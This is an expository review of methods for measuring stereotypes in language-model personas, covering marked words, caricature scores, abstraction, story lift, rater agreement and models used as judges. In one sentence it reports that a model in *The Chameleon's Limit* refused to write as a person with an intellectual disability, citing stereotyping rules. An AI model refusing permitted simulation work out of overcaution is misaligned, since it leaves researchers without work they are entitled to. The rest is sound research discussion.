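Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, introduced this method to research on language models. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The prompts covered 15 groups, which combined five racial or ethnic categories with three genders. Each model wrote 90 descriptions per group between December 2022 and May 2023, for a total of 2,700 across both models. Both models are long out of date, but later studies still use the method.

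For a combined group such as Black women, a word counted as marked only if it passed the threshold against both descriptions of White people and descriptions of men. In GPT-4's descriptions, the marked words for Black women included "strength" and "resilience". For Asian women they included "petite" and "delicate", for Latina women "vibrant" and "curves", and for Middle Eastern women "hijab" and "modest". The marked words for non-binary people were mostly about gender itself, such as "identity" and "norms".

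None of the top words was negative, so a search for insults would have found nothing wrong. On a scale from −1 to 1, a sentiment program scored GPT-4's descriptions 0.83 on average and GPT-3.5's 0.93.

A flattering trait is still a stereotype if the model gives it to nearly every member of a group. Cheng and colleagues cite research that links the ideal of the strong Black woman to psychological distress and poor health. If a hospital consulted simulated Black women who were always resilient, it might conclude that Black women need less support than other patients.

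Attempts to avoid stereotypes can also show up in a model's word choices. In GPT-3.5's descriptions, "independent" was a top word only for women. The researchers suspect that efforts to reduce bias caused this, and they point out that calling only women independent suggests that independence in a woman is notable.

Not every marked word is a stereotype. The prompts asked for a description, and appearance differs between groups, so "curly" for Black people is partly accurate. The formula can't separate such words from stereotypes like "resilience". Cheng's team separated them by reading the lists alongside research on stereotypes, and other readers might disagree with their judgments.

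### Why a list of stereotypes isn't enough

*Marked Personas* used a different method to compare the models' texts with human writing. An earlier study had asked Black and White Americans to describe themselves, and then to describe themselves as if they were of the other race. Cheng's team counted how many words in these descriptions and in the models' came from existing lists of stereotypes about Black and White people. The models' descriptions contained more of these words.

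This is weaker evidence of stereotyping than it sounds, because a model that often mentions physique will score high on such a list whichever group it describes. GPT-3.5 even used words from the list of stereotypes about Black people more often for White people than for Black people, in sentences such as "A white man is generally tall and athletic". The models also used only the favourable or neutral words on the list, such as "tall" and "athletic", and never words like "violent" or "lazy", while the human texts used a wider range.

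The list also missed "resilience", the main reason the researchers wanted a method that needs no list. Marked words can find a stereotype nobody thought to look for, but they can't show that a word is a stereotype. For example, Lutz and colleagues found fewer Black personas with words such as "resilience" when the prompt used names or interviews, but that doesn't show whether the remaining personas used such words more often than Black people do.

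### Real people have distinctive words too

In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for marked words in people's own writing as well as in the models' answers, a comparison that had been missing. They asked 126 Americans six open questions, such as "Please describe your average day". GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions as personas matched to those people, producing 9,072 texts. The other groups were compared with White people as the reference group. The models date from 2024, and the last tests were run in May 2025.

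| Group | Some marked words in the models' answers | Some marked words in people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Black | resilience, justice, jazz, Atlanta | skills, career, tech, friendly |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestor, elders, wisdom, land | business, helping, festival, native |
| Asian | immigrant, expectations, kimchi, heritage | math, anime, student, games |
| Hispanic | abuela, salsa, roots, heritage | god, science, technical, freedom |

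The models wrote far more about race and heritage than the participants did, even when the prompt also gave the persona's age, gender, job, nationality and relationship status.

Many readers would have called "math" and "anime" stereotypes if a model had written them, but here Asian participants used them to describe themselves. The words may reflect something real about the group, or only about this sample. There were 26 Asian participants, and the formula treats every use of a word as separate evidence, so a few keen fans could put "anime" on the list. "Student" is also on the list, so the Asian participants may simply have been younger than the White ones.

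These lists, like people's stereotypes, also depend on the reference group. Suppose "family" makes up 1.2% of the words in text about Hispanic people, 1.2% in text about Asian people and 0.8% in text about White people. "Family" can be a marked word for Hispanic people when they are compared with White people, but not with Asian people.

Treating White people as the default also makes it harder to notice stereotypes of them. In the models' answers, the words that set White personas apart included "Midwest", "hiking" and "honesty", which aren't neutral. Answers to prompts that leave out race could be the reference instead, but they aren't neutral either if the model answers as a White person by default.

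### Variety and novelty

Word lists don't show how varied the answers are. Narayanan Venkit's team therefore measured semantic diversity, which is the average cosine distance between the Sentence-BERT embeddings of every pair of answers from one group. They also measured novelty:

novelty = 2 × |average distance within the group − average distance across all answers|

The published diversity scores go up to 1.97, but the average cosine distance for a large set of texts can't be much above 1. The actual calculation must have differed from the printed formula, so the order of the groups is more informative than the scores themselves.

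When the prompt gave only a race, answers from White personas varied the most, followed by those from Black, Hispanic, Asian and American Indian or Alaska Native personas. People's own answers varied more than the models' in every group, and the amount of variation differed much less between groups. Part of the gap between models and people is unsurprising, because all the Asian personas, for example, shared one prompt, while the Asian participants were 26 different people. The White personas also shared one prompt, so this doesn't explain why the models' answers varied less for minority personas.

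The researchers interpret high novelty as a sign that the models exaggerate differences between racial groups. The formula doesn't support this, because it never compares one group's answers with another's. If the average distance across all answers is 0.5, a group whose answers are all alike, with an average distance of 0.3, gets a novelty score of 0.4 whatever its answers are about. In the published results, the novelty ranking is exactly the diversity ranking in reverse, so the two scores are closer to one finding about flattening than to two. The marked words are better evidence that the models exaggerate differences between groups.

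### When identity crowds out the topic

A model answering as a persona can also err by talking about the persona's identity when the question is about something else. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) call this caricature in *CoMPosT*. To count as caricature, the text must be recognizably different from a default person's (individuation) and must overemphasize the persona's defining features at the expense of the topic (exaggeration). This definition of exaggeration, unlike the one for survey answers, involves no comparison with real people.

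Cheng, Piccardi and Yang had GPT-4 write comments for an online forum as 15 personas, including one identified only as a "person", on topics ranging from health to reading guitar music. On guitar music, one non-binary persona described an "empowering journey" that "transcends the limits of gender", while a male persona said the step-by-step guide was helpful.

To test individuation, the researchers trained a classifier to tell a persona's comments from the plain person's comments on the same topic, using their embeddings. Its average accuracy was above the 50% expected by chance for every persona. When the researchers switched from forum comments to interview questions, accuracy was above 95% for every persona. Because so many personas pass, the test is of little use for detecting caricature. An answer that opens with "As a nonbinary person" is easy to recognise even if the rest is the same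 as anyone else's.

Exaggeration is harder to measure. The method uses two extra sets of text: comments by the persona with no topic given, and comments by the plain person on the topic. The weighted log-odds formula finds the words that distinguish the two sets. When the persona is a non-binary person and the topic is how to dress for a funeral, the persona words include "gender" and "identity", and the topic words include "family" and "black".

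Each word then gets an embedding, which is the average for the sentences that contain it. Subtracting the average of the topic words from the average of the persona words gives an axis that runs from the topic to the persona. The researchers measure the cosine similarity between each answer and this axis, average it over 100 answers and rescale it:

exaggeration = (answer − plain person on the topic) / (persona without a topic − plain person on the topic)

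For example, if the similarities are −0.30 for the plain person, 0.50 for the persona without a topic and 0.26 for the persona's answers on the topic, the score is 0.56/0.80, or 0.70. A score of 0 means the persona's answers keep to the topic as much as the plain person's do, and a score of 1 means they are as far along the axis as they would be if the prompt had given no topic.

In the forum comments, the average score was highest for non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. Broad topics produced higher scores than specific ones, and scores fell as the researchers narrowed the topic in steps from "health" to a detailed question about coping during a dark period. Asking specific questions is therefore an easy way to reduce this kind of caricature, at least in GPT-4. *Shachi* (2025) later built the test into a general framework for simulations, but ran it on the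 even older GPT-3.5.

### Where the caricature score misfires

The score depends on what the model writes about when the prompt doesn't set a topic. When GPT-4 wrote as a woman, it reviewed vacuum cleaners, so the persona words for a woman included "vacuum", "cleaner" and "suction". It reviewed laptops when writing as a man, which produced words such as "battery" and "performance".

This makes the score nearly useless for detecting stereotypes of women. Suppose a female persona, asked about holidays, writes only about cooking for everyone and looking after the children. The score would probably be low, because nothing in the answer resembles a vacuum cleaner review and "family" is one of the topic words for holidays. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang acknowledge that the women's comments contained gender stereotypes but had low caricature scores, so the low scores are not evidence that GPT-4 stereotyped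 women less than other groups.

Other persona words have little to do with identity. Those for a 40-year-old include "hello", "cheers" and "forward", which are typical of someone introducing themselves on a forum, so a friendly greeting could raise the score.

Sometimes the persona's identity is relevant to the topic. For a Black persona asked about removing historic statues, the persona words include "race" and "racism", and the topic words include "history" and "past". Much of the American debate about statues concerns monuments to people who fought for slavery. An answer about racism is therefore on topic, but it still moves the score towards caricature.

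To check the score against people, researchers would need real members of the group to answer the same questions. If non-binary guitarists rarely mention gender when they discuss sheet music, the model's answers exaggerate how often they do. The guitar example is convincing without such data only because the model's answers are so plainly off topic.

### Abstract language as a sign of stereotyping

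Stereotypes may show in how a text describes someone as well as in what it says. Psychologists have found that people use more abstract language for behaviour they expect from a group and more concrete language for behaviour that surprises them. Someone who thinks Germans are punctual might say that a German colleague "is reliable" when he is on time, but that he "arrived at 9:20 on Tuesday" when he is late.

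Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025), in *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, tested six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The models wrote short texts about people with a stereotypical trait (a German who is always on time), its opposite (not always on time) or an unrelated one (hates mice). Each model wrote as a plain assistant and as 11 personas, such as a conservative or a Millennial.

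The researchers measured abstraction in three ways. They averaged the words' concreteness ratings, which run from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete). They measured specificity partly by how far down a hierarchy a noun falls ("dachshund" is below "dog", which is below "animal"). They also counted negations, because people use more of them when someone defies a stereotype.

The expected pattern mostly failed to appear. These are the concreteness scores for texts by the plain assistant.

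| | Stereotypical trait | Its opposite | Unrelated trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.00 | 3.03 | 3.04 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.99 | 2.93 | 2.96 |

The differences are tiny, and in Qwen the stereotypical texts were slightly more concrete, the opposite of what was expected. Negations appeared almost only where the prompt contained "not". Personas changed the wording but hardly changed how abstract it was. Millennial personas described Millennials no more concretely than personas from other generations did, although people tend to be less abstract about their own group.

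Sommerauer and colleagues found almost no difference in abstraction between the models' texts about expected and unexpected behaviour. They conclude that all the texts are abstract and therefore stereotyped, whatever the trait. That doesn't follow, because the theory links stereotypes to such a difference. A text about a German who hates mice may be abstract only because these models write in general terms about everything.

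The team also collected Reddit comments in which people say which stereotypes are true of them. These comments scored 3.35 for concreteness, higher than the models' averages of 3.06 for Llama and 2.92 for Qwen. If low concreteness were enough to show stereotyping, the comments would be less stereotyped than the mouse story. The study is good evidence that the personas made little difference to how concretely the models wrote, but abstraction looks like a poor test for stereotypes in text from these models.

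### Stories and the facts they invent

*StereoTales* examines the facts about a story's main character rather than the story's wording. Each prompt specifies one fact about the character, such as being non-binary, and a situation, such as a job interview. A model writes the story and has to invent the rest. Three language models then extract the character's job, income, religion and other details from each story. The dataset has about 650,000 stories in ten languages.

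The researchers measured each association by its lift:

lift = P(detail | fixed fact) / P(detail)

Lift is a trait's rate within a group divided by its rate among all characters. If 10% of all characters have creative jobs and 30% of non-binary characters do, the lift is 3. The study kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. All 23 models linked being non-binary with creative work, and 12 linked being Jewish with finance.

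Lift is close to the representativeness ratio in the kernel-of-truth account of stereotypes, but both of its percentages come from the model's own stories. Lift can therefore be high even when a link is accurate, such as the one between being old and being retired. A researcher could check whether the model exaggerates by comparing the percentages with employment statistics. This check suits jobs because official figures exist for many groups, which is not the case for traits such as resilience.

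When a model produced a harmful association, about half the time it did so in only one or two of the ten languages, so testing only in English would miss many of these associations. Telling the models not to use stereotypes tended to reduce harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

These results come from stories about characters rather than answers from personas, so they may not carry over to synthetic respondents. The method would still apply, because a researcher could ask personas to describe their day and record the jobs and beliefs the models invent for them.

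### Problems with the measuring tools

Comparing a model's text with people's text also picks up the model's general style. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) applied the log-odds formula to 145,090 texts to find the phrases most characteristic of each model. GLM-4-32B's included "beautifully captures" and "resonates deeply", while Qwen3-32B's included "let's build". If a study compared GLM-4-32B personas with people, "resonates" might seem characteristic of the personas' demographic group. Comparing two personas from the same model avoids much of this problem because their shared style cancels out.

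Language models tend to write more cheerfully than people do. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) rated the happiness of the words in each answer and found an average of 5.99 for personas and 5.60 for people. In Narayanan Venkit's study, Hispanic personas scored 0.81 for positive sentiment and Hispanic participants 0.48, but the models were more positive than people for every racial group. The gap for Hispanic personas could therefore be about ethnicity only to the extent that it exceeds the gap for White personas.

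Embeddings used to score text can themselves be biased. *Profiling Bias in LLMs* (2024) examined the embeddings of twelve language models and found that they linked men's and women's names to warmth and competence in ways that largely match human stereotypes. Such associations could affect studies like *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025), which uses semantic similarity to score generated text on the same two qualities. If the model used for scoring places a group's name closer to "warm", a text can score as warmer just because it names that group. Removing names and identity words reduces the risk, but other words, such as "hijab", can still reveal the group.

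One check is to repeat the analysis with a different tool. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) did this for the finding, unrelated to personas, that two answers from the same model resemble each other more than two people's answers do. It used other embedding programs and a count of shared four-character sequences, which involves no embeddings. The count and the main embedding measure showed a gap in the same direction in 97.7% of the 299 combinations of model and language. The researchers also had to allow for length, since the models' answers were about four times as long as people's.

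Comparing answers by their shared character sequences avoids learned associations, such as one between women and warmth, but it can't detect that "resilient" and "strong" mean nearly the same thing. No text measure can assess an answer that the model refuses to write. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), one model sometimes refused to introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability, citing rules against stereotyping vulnerable groups.

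## Human judgement in labelling an answer as stereotyped or genuine

Text measures can show that a persona's answers differ from people's, but a list of marked words doesn't show which ones are stereotypes. To find out, researchers usually ask people to read the answers and label them. The labels depend on the guideline, how many answers each rater sees and who the raters are.

### From guideline to label

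A guideline tells raters what to look for and which labels they can choose. *SeeGULL* (Jha, Davani and colleagues, 2023) used one to build a dataset of stereotypes about nationalities, Indian states and US states. Its raters labelled short pairs, such as "Italian, gangsters", rather than persona answers, but the steps are much the same. Three older language models proposed nearly 81,000 pairs. The researchers kept the most distinctive pairs for each region, and three people living there labelled each one as stereotypical, non-stereotypical or unsure. Raters had to explain any "unsure" label. The "non-stereotypical" label covered facts, such as "Irish, Ireland", as well as random associations.

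The guideline instructed raters to say whether people commonly hold the belief, and stressed that they shouldn't say whether they held it themselves. Someone who knows that few Italians are gangsters would answer no to "Is this true of Italians?" but yes to "Do people believe this of Italians?" Only the second question identifies stereotypes, and only those that raters recognise. Measuring how far a belief departs from the facts requires data on the group.

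The last step is to combine the raters' labels into one. Jha and colleagues published every rater's label and let users choose how many raters must agree. At least one rater marked 7,750 of the pairs about nationalities as stereotypes, but all three agreed on only 1,171. Requiring all three to agree therefore removes 85% of those pairs.

In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues found that four earlier datasets often lacked a clear account of what they were measuring and relied on ambiguous or unstated assumptions about stereotyping. Labels for persona answers can have the same problems. If a guideline says only "mark the stereotyped answers", one rater may mark insults, another may mark false claims, and a third may mark anything that mentions the group. High agreement wouldn't solve this, because the raters might all be marking insults.

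SeeGULL partly answers this criticism by measuring offensiveness separately. Raters gave "kind" and "patriotic" the lowest possible score for offensiveness, although both appear in the dataset as stereotypes of several nationalities. But only three people rated each term, all of them in North America. Their ratings for "poor" and "smell bad" ranged from not offensive to extremely offensive.

### Would a member say this, and is it a stereotype?

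Raters of persona answers must judge separately whether a member of the group would say this and whether it is a stereotype of the group. Here are four possible answers from a blind persona asked about the local buses.

| | Not a stereotype | A stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| A member might well say it | "They're late most mornings, and there's nothing on Sundays." | "I never go anywhere without my sister, so I wouldn't know." |
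| A member would hardly say it | "The network offers robust connectivity and a seamless passenger experience." | "My hearing is so sharp that I know each bus from a mile away." |

The answer about the sister is plausible, since some blind people rely on a relative to get around, but it also matches a common belief that blind people are helpless. The answer about connectivity has nothing to do with blindness, but hardly anyone talks like that. If raters are told to judge only whether an answer is "authentic", they have no good way to record either case.

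Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, had ten carers and professionals talk to personas with Down syndrome. The system drew on published accounts of the condition, and participants thought much of the content was accurate, but they found some of the speech implausible. One participant said a recommendation was the right advice, but that a person with Down syndrome "would never say this". Others found the sentences too long and polished, with every reply giving an answer, then a reason, then a question. The participants' main complaint about stereotyping was that the personas were always cheerful. A single authenticity score would have combined the complaints about plausibility and stereotyping, so the developers wouldn't have known whether to shorten the sentences or vary the mood.

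General quality ratings are even less useful for finding stereotypes. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), people compared ten AI-generated persona descriptions with ten written by novices. They found the AI-generated ones clearer, more consistent and more informative, but also more positive and more stereotypical. In *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, a study of Bangladesh, human answers scored higher than the models' on a scale of how people perceive personas. That alone doesn't show the models' answers were stereotyped, since people can also give an answer a low score for sounding stiff.

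### One answer or a hundred

For almost any answer, a large group has at least one member who would give it, so it is more useful to ask how many members would give it than whether any would.

Suppose 30% of blind people would mention their eyesight when asked about the buses, and a model given a blind persona mentions it 95% of the time. A rater who sees one of the model's answers has no reason to label it stereotyped, since nearly a third of blind people would say something similar. If 100 raters each see one answer, they may label all 100 genuine. But someone who read the whole set would conclude that nearly all blind people bring up their eyesight when asked about the buses.

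Raters can detect a remark that the model overuses much more easily in a set of answers than in a single answer. If 30% of blind people would mention their eyesight but 95% of the model's answers do, the chance that ten answers all mention it is 0.3¹⁰ (about 6 in a million) for people and 0.95¹⁰ (about 60%) for the model. Raters may not know the true rate among blind people, so it would be better to also show them ten real answers, without saying which set came from people. Single answers are still worth rating because they show which remark caused the problem.

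The cheerfulness that Wu and colleagues found is a problem of this kind. A single cheerful reply is unremarkable, but one participant complained that "everything has an exclamation point". The system's automatic stereotype detector checked each sentence separately, so it couldn't pick up a mood shared by every reply. The detector scored 99% for Down syndrome stereotypes, but the test set had only 34 of these. GPT-4 had also produced most of the Down syndrome examples by expanding 30 sentences, so the test sentences probably resembled the training sentences closely.

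### Measuring agreement

When two raters disagree a lot, at least one of them is not measuring what the researchers want. The simplest check is the share of answers to which they give the same label, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each label the same 100 answers.

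| | Rater 2: stereotype | Rater 2: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: stereotype | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Rater 1: not | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 80 of 100 answers, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Each rater labels 30% of the answers "stereotype". If they assigned labels at random at that rate, they would both say "stereotype" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of answers and both say "not" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so the chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

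Kappa depends on how common each label is. Suppose both raters say "stereotype" on only 5 answers and "not" on 75, and they disagree on the other 20, with each rater saying "stereotype" on half of those. They still agree on 80 of 100 answers, but kappa falls to 0.22. Two studies with equally careful raters can therefore report very different kappas because one model produced fewer stereotypes.

Kappa also doesn't show whether one rater is stricter. If Rater 1 labels all 20 disputed answers in the original example "stereotype", kappa rises slightly, to 0.55. Two outsiders who share a mistaken idea of blind people can reach a kappa of 1.

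For ratings on a scale, researchers often use weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two raters.

Kappa can also show when the evidence that two sources of labels agree is weak. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) used a model to adapt persona descriptions to new groups, then checked 210 of the results for added stereotypes. Human ratings flagged 9 of them, and GPT-5.5 flagged 12. The totals are close, but kappa could be anywhere from −0.05, if the two flagged completely different personas, to 0.85, if GPT-5.5 flagged all 9 of the human cases.

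### What a majority vote hides

The same study averaged four raters' scores on a 1-to-5 scale and flagged a persona if the average was below 4. If three raters give a 5 and one gives a 1, the average is 4 and the persona passes. The fourth rater may have been careless, or may have been the only one who recognized the stereotype.

A majority vote can hide a group's view. Suppose 20 members of a group and 80 outsiders label an answer. If 16 of the members (80%) and 24 of the outsiders (30%) call it a stereotype, the total is 40 out of 100, so the final label is "not a stereotype". Reporting the two groups separately shows the disagreement. With only 20 members, the 80% is uncertain, but even the low end of its 95% interval (about 58% to 92%) is well above the outsiders' 30%.

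Taking a separate majority label for each group can also hide disagreement within a group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of an angry Reddit comment about laws on women's bodies. Of four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. The four men all chose the second or third point. The two groups have the same average, and the women's most common answer is "not offensive at all", even though one woman chose the opposite extreme.

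The largest disagreements may be between ordinary raters and experts. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 Americans labelled the same 350 chatbot conversations as safe or unsafe. Unfair bias was only one of several possible reasons for "unsafe", so these aren't stereotype labels, but few datasets have so many ratings of each item. The majority of raters and the safety expert disagreed on 34% of the conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the majority "safe" in 30%, and the reverse happened in 4%. Neither label is automatically right, so a study that published only one would hide disagreement on about a third of its data.

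Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor-quality work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The 19 included 6 of the 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latino raters. The difference could easily be chance, but a rater who labels everything "safe" may be careless or may sincerely see no problem, and the researchers acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart.

In their results, which group agrees most also depends on the measure. Latino raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, which, like kappa, usually corrects for chance agreement, while White raters had the largest share choosing the most popular label. One possible reason for the difference is that a group that calls nearly everything safe will have high raw agreement but a much lower kappa.

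A good report includes the number of raters in each group, the share who answered yes to each question, and the agreement within and between groups. It also includes the number of raters the researchers removed from each group. Publishing the individual labels lets readers try other thresholds.

### Who should rate?

Members of a group aren't always the best judges of which stereotypes about it exist, because other people may hold beliefs about the group that members have never heard. But members seem the obvious people to ask whether one of them would give a particular answer.

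Jha and colleagues tested this by giving the same pairs to three more raters, who identified with a group from the region but lived in North America. None of the three raters in South Asia recognised "Indian, smell bad" as a common belief, but all three in North America did. For "Iranian, cruel", two of the three raters living in Iran's region recognised the belief and none of those in North America did. All the raters had ties to the region, so these are differences between insiders, and they suggest that where members of a group live affects which stereotypes they know.

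With three raters inside the region and three outside, though, a single pair is weak evidence of a difference between the two places. Jha's team counted a pair as a stereotype in a place if at least two of the three raters there recognised it. If half the people in both places know a belief, there is a 25% probability that it will count as a stereotype only inside the region, and a 25% probability that it will count only outside. The team report that at least 10% of the stereotypes were present only outside the region, which chance could explain.

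*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) compared how raters from inside and outside the group labelled emotion in tweets written in African American English. Pairs of in-group raters often agreed most, mixed pairs less and out-group pairs least, but the largest reported difference in kappa was only 0.07. In-group raters also saw more emotion in the tweets overall, which kappa alone would not have shown. The exception was disgust, which out-group raters saw more of in tweets that used a lot of the dialect. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that group members and outsiders hardly differed in toxicity labels and rewording, so researchers should check whether the choice of raters matters for their task.

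Raters can also bring their own stereotypes. One carer in the Down syndrome study said that teamwork was never strong in any of the children with Down syndrome she had worked with. Another thought that only someone "very high functioning" could work in customer service. Both spoke from experience, but they were generalising about a group that the carers described as extremely varied. A rater with such expectations may reject a capable persona as unrealistic and accept a limited one as genuine. Wu and colleagues treat carers as a good proxy where people can't give feedback themselves, but the study can't show whether people with Down syndrome would have agreed with them.

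People can also stereotype their own group. In the study by Graham, Nosek and Haidt, liberals and conservatives exaggerated the differences between the two groups, including when they described their own.

### Does membership give authority?

Standpoint theory, from feminist philosophy, holds that people's position in society affects what they can know. People who face a prejudice are often better able to recognise it, because they have to deal with it while others can ignore it. This is a good reason to include members of the group being described among the raters. It might also explain why South Asians in North America recognised an insult that raters in South Asia didn't.

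The philosopher Alison Wylie, who defends a version of the theory, thinks that members of a group gain such knowledge through experience and reflection rather than automatically, and that some have more of it than others. Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, another philosopher, objects to deferring to whichever member of a group happens to be in the room, since the people who get into the room are often unusual. His objection applies to online labelling work, because a blind person who does it is comfortable with computers, has time to spare and probably uses a screen reader, none of which is true of all blind people.

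Group members may also have a claim to take part that doesn't depend on being more accurate. If a city plans its bus service using simulated blind people, real blind people have a stake in whether the simulation is any good. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes the accuracy of an estimate from the legitimacy of the process. Researchers who hire members as raters should say whether they are seeking accuracy or legitimacy, because accuracy requires a representative sample, while legitimacy may require raters the community has chosen.

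Even if groups differ on average, it's a mistake to assume that a particular member shares the average view. Statisticians call this the ecological fallacy. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether knowing raters' groups helps predict their individual labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans and trained a model with a separate component for each rater. They then added components shared by raters of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned raters to groups at random.

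The group components made no significant difference. For women, the average score was 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with the real groups and 62.41 with random ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Groups may still label differently, because the model had already learned from about 22 labels by each rater, and gender may add little to what those labels show.

Later studies had similar results. Occhipinti and colleagues cite two from 2025, one of them by Orlikowski's team, in which demographic labels predicted a rater's judgements less well than the rater's own past labels or values did. But Orlikowski and colleagues expect group membership to matter more when the texts are about the rater's own group, as they are in stereotype labelling. They cite earlier research in which LGBTQ raters tended to find homophobic content more toxic. This is an average, so a study needs several members of each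 group rather than one to represent it.

### Models as stand-in raters

Human labelling is expensive. Labelling the short pairs in SeeGULL cost $23,100, at about 50 cents each. Many researchers therefore use a language model to label answers, sometimes giving it the persona of the group whose judgement they want.

Amin and colleagues make the best case for this. They asked models to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic, then compared the estimates with the answers of at least 50 members of each group. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels.

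That is enough to beat a very small panel, but a handful of labels is far too few to detect most differences between groups.

The models also beat people who were guessing what others would say, including members guessing about their own group. But their errors grew as the groups became rarer or more specific. Most models were worse than people at judging how men's and non-binary people's reactions to the same comment would differ. Letting the models reason first often made their estimates worse. The researchers think the models shifted from estimating what the group would say to applying a general definition of toxicity.

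Models do worse when researchers compare their ratings of offensiveness and politeness with each group's own. In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, all now old, including GPT-4. Without a persona, most models' ratings were closer to those of White raters than to those of Black or Asian raters. Naming the group in the prompt didn't reliably help. For offensiveness, it brought GPT-3.5 closer to Black raters but made no difference for GPT-4. It moved both models further from Black raters on politeness.

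Some of the gap could be noise, since there were fewer Black and Asian raters and small samples make any model look worse. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this in a larger study that used some of the same data. The gaps shrank when they matched the number of raters, but trained models were still closest to White raters.

Their study covers 23 open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and 43,402 human ratings of how offensive, polite or intimate a text is. The researchers compared each model's probabilities for the five points on the rating scale with the spread of ratings in each group. They then added a profile, such as "Black" or "woman", and measured whether the model's probabilities moved closer to that group's ratings.

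Profiles moved base models closer to every group's raters on average. They moved models trained to follow instructions closer to White raters and men, but further from Black raters, Asian raters and women. The harm was greatest for offensiveness, where the profile "Black" moved these models about 0.3 points further from Black raters on the five-point scale. Larger models were no better at using profiles.

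The paper concludes that the profiles move models towards a stereotype. In one of its examples, Asian raters found emails less polite than average, but the profile "Asian" made the models rate them as more polite. This example is weaker than it looks, because the models rated emails far too low without a profile (0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.58 for people) and nearly any profile raised the ratings. Subtracting one profile's effect from another's removes this shared shift, and doing so with the published figures gives more mixed results.

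| Difference in average rating (0 to 1) | People | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.106 |
| Offensiveness, women minus men | −0.003 | +0.043 |
| Politeness, Black minus White | +0.029 | −0.048 |
| Politeness, Asian minus White | −0.026 | −0.022 |
| Intimacy, Black minus White | +0.043 | +0.047 |

The models exaggerated the first difference and reversed the third, but the last two are close to the human figures. The second row is the clearest sign of a stereotype, because the models predicted that women would take more offence than men, while women's and men's actual ratings hardly differed.

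The earlier study *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) concludes, more reassuringly, that researchers can use models to label social science data without substantial harm to how groups are represented. Across four datasets and three models, how much people disagreed about a text predicted the models' agreement with them better than the raters' demographics did. But this is compatible with a real gap between groups. If a model agreed with 90% of people on clear cases and 50% on disputed ones, disagreement would be the stronger predictor even if the model agreed with White raters five points more often than with Black raters throughout.

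### When the model marks its own work

Using a persona-conditioned model to judge whether persona answers are stereotyped is circular, because the model checks the answers against the same assumptions about the group that it used to write them.

In the bus example, 30% of blind people mention their eyesight, while the model's blind persona does so 95% of the time. Suppose the same model, with the same persona, judges 100 of its own answers and 100 real ones, and accepts an answer as genuine if it mentions eyesight. It would accept 95 of its own answers and only 30 of the real ones, so the study would conclude that the model's answers are more typical of blind people than the answers blind people actually gave.

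Using a different model as the judge helps only if that model doesn't share the stereotype, and asking the judge to explain its labels may not reveal the problem. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), names and dialect affected models' labels, such as whether a writer was educated or a text's tone was professional, but their explanations rarely mentioned this influence. A judge with this bias could mark down a persona for writing the way many members of the group do.

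Researchers can avoid this circularity by hiding real members' answers among the persona answers and checking how often the judge rejects the real ones. In the example, it would reject 70 out of 100, which would reveal the problem. They can also have people label a sample. *Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025) did this because its judge, GPT-4o mini, might have been biased when comparing the quality of answers with and without a demographic persona.

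Such a check is most informative when it covers each question separately. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026), a model and three people who were Singaporean or had lived in Singapore for at least five years compared pairs of persona answers. The model agreed with people about which answer was better overall (weighted kappa 0.57) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.55). Its kappa with people was 0.63 for which answer better matched the values the persona was supposed to hold, but only 0.32 for which sounded more authentic. People may also agree less with each other about authenticity, and three raters are very few. Still, a researcher who checked only the overall verdict would not have seen that the model was least reliable on authenticity.
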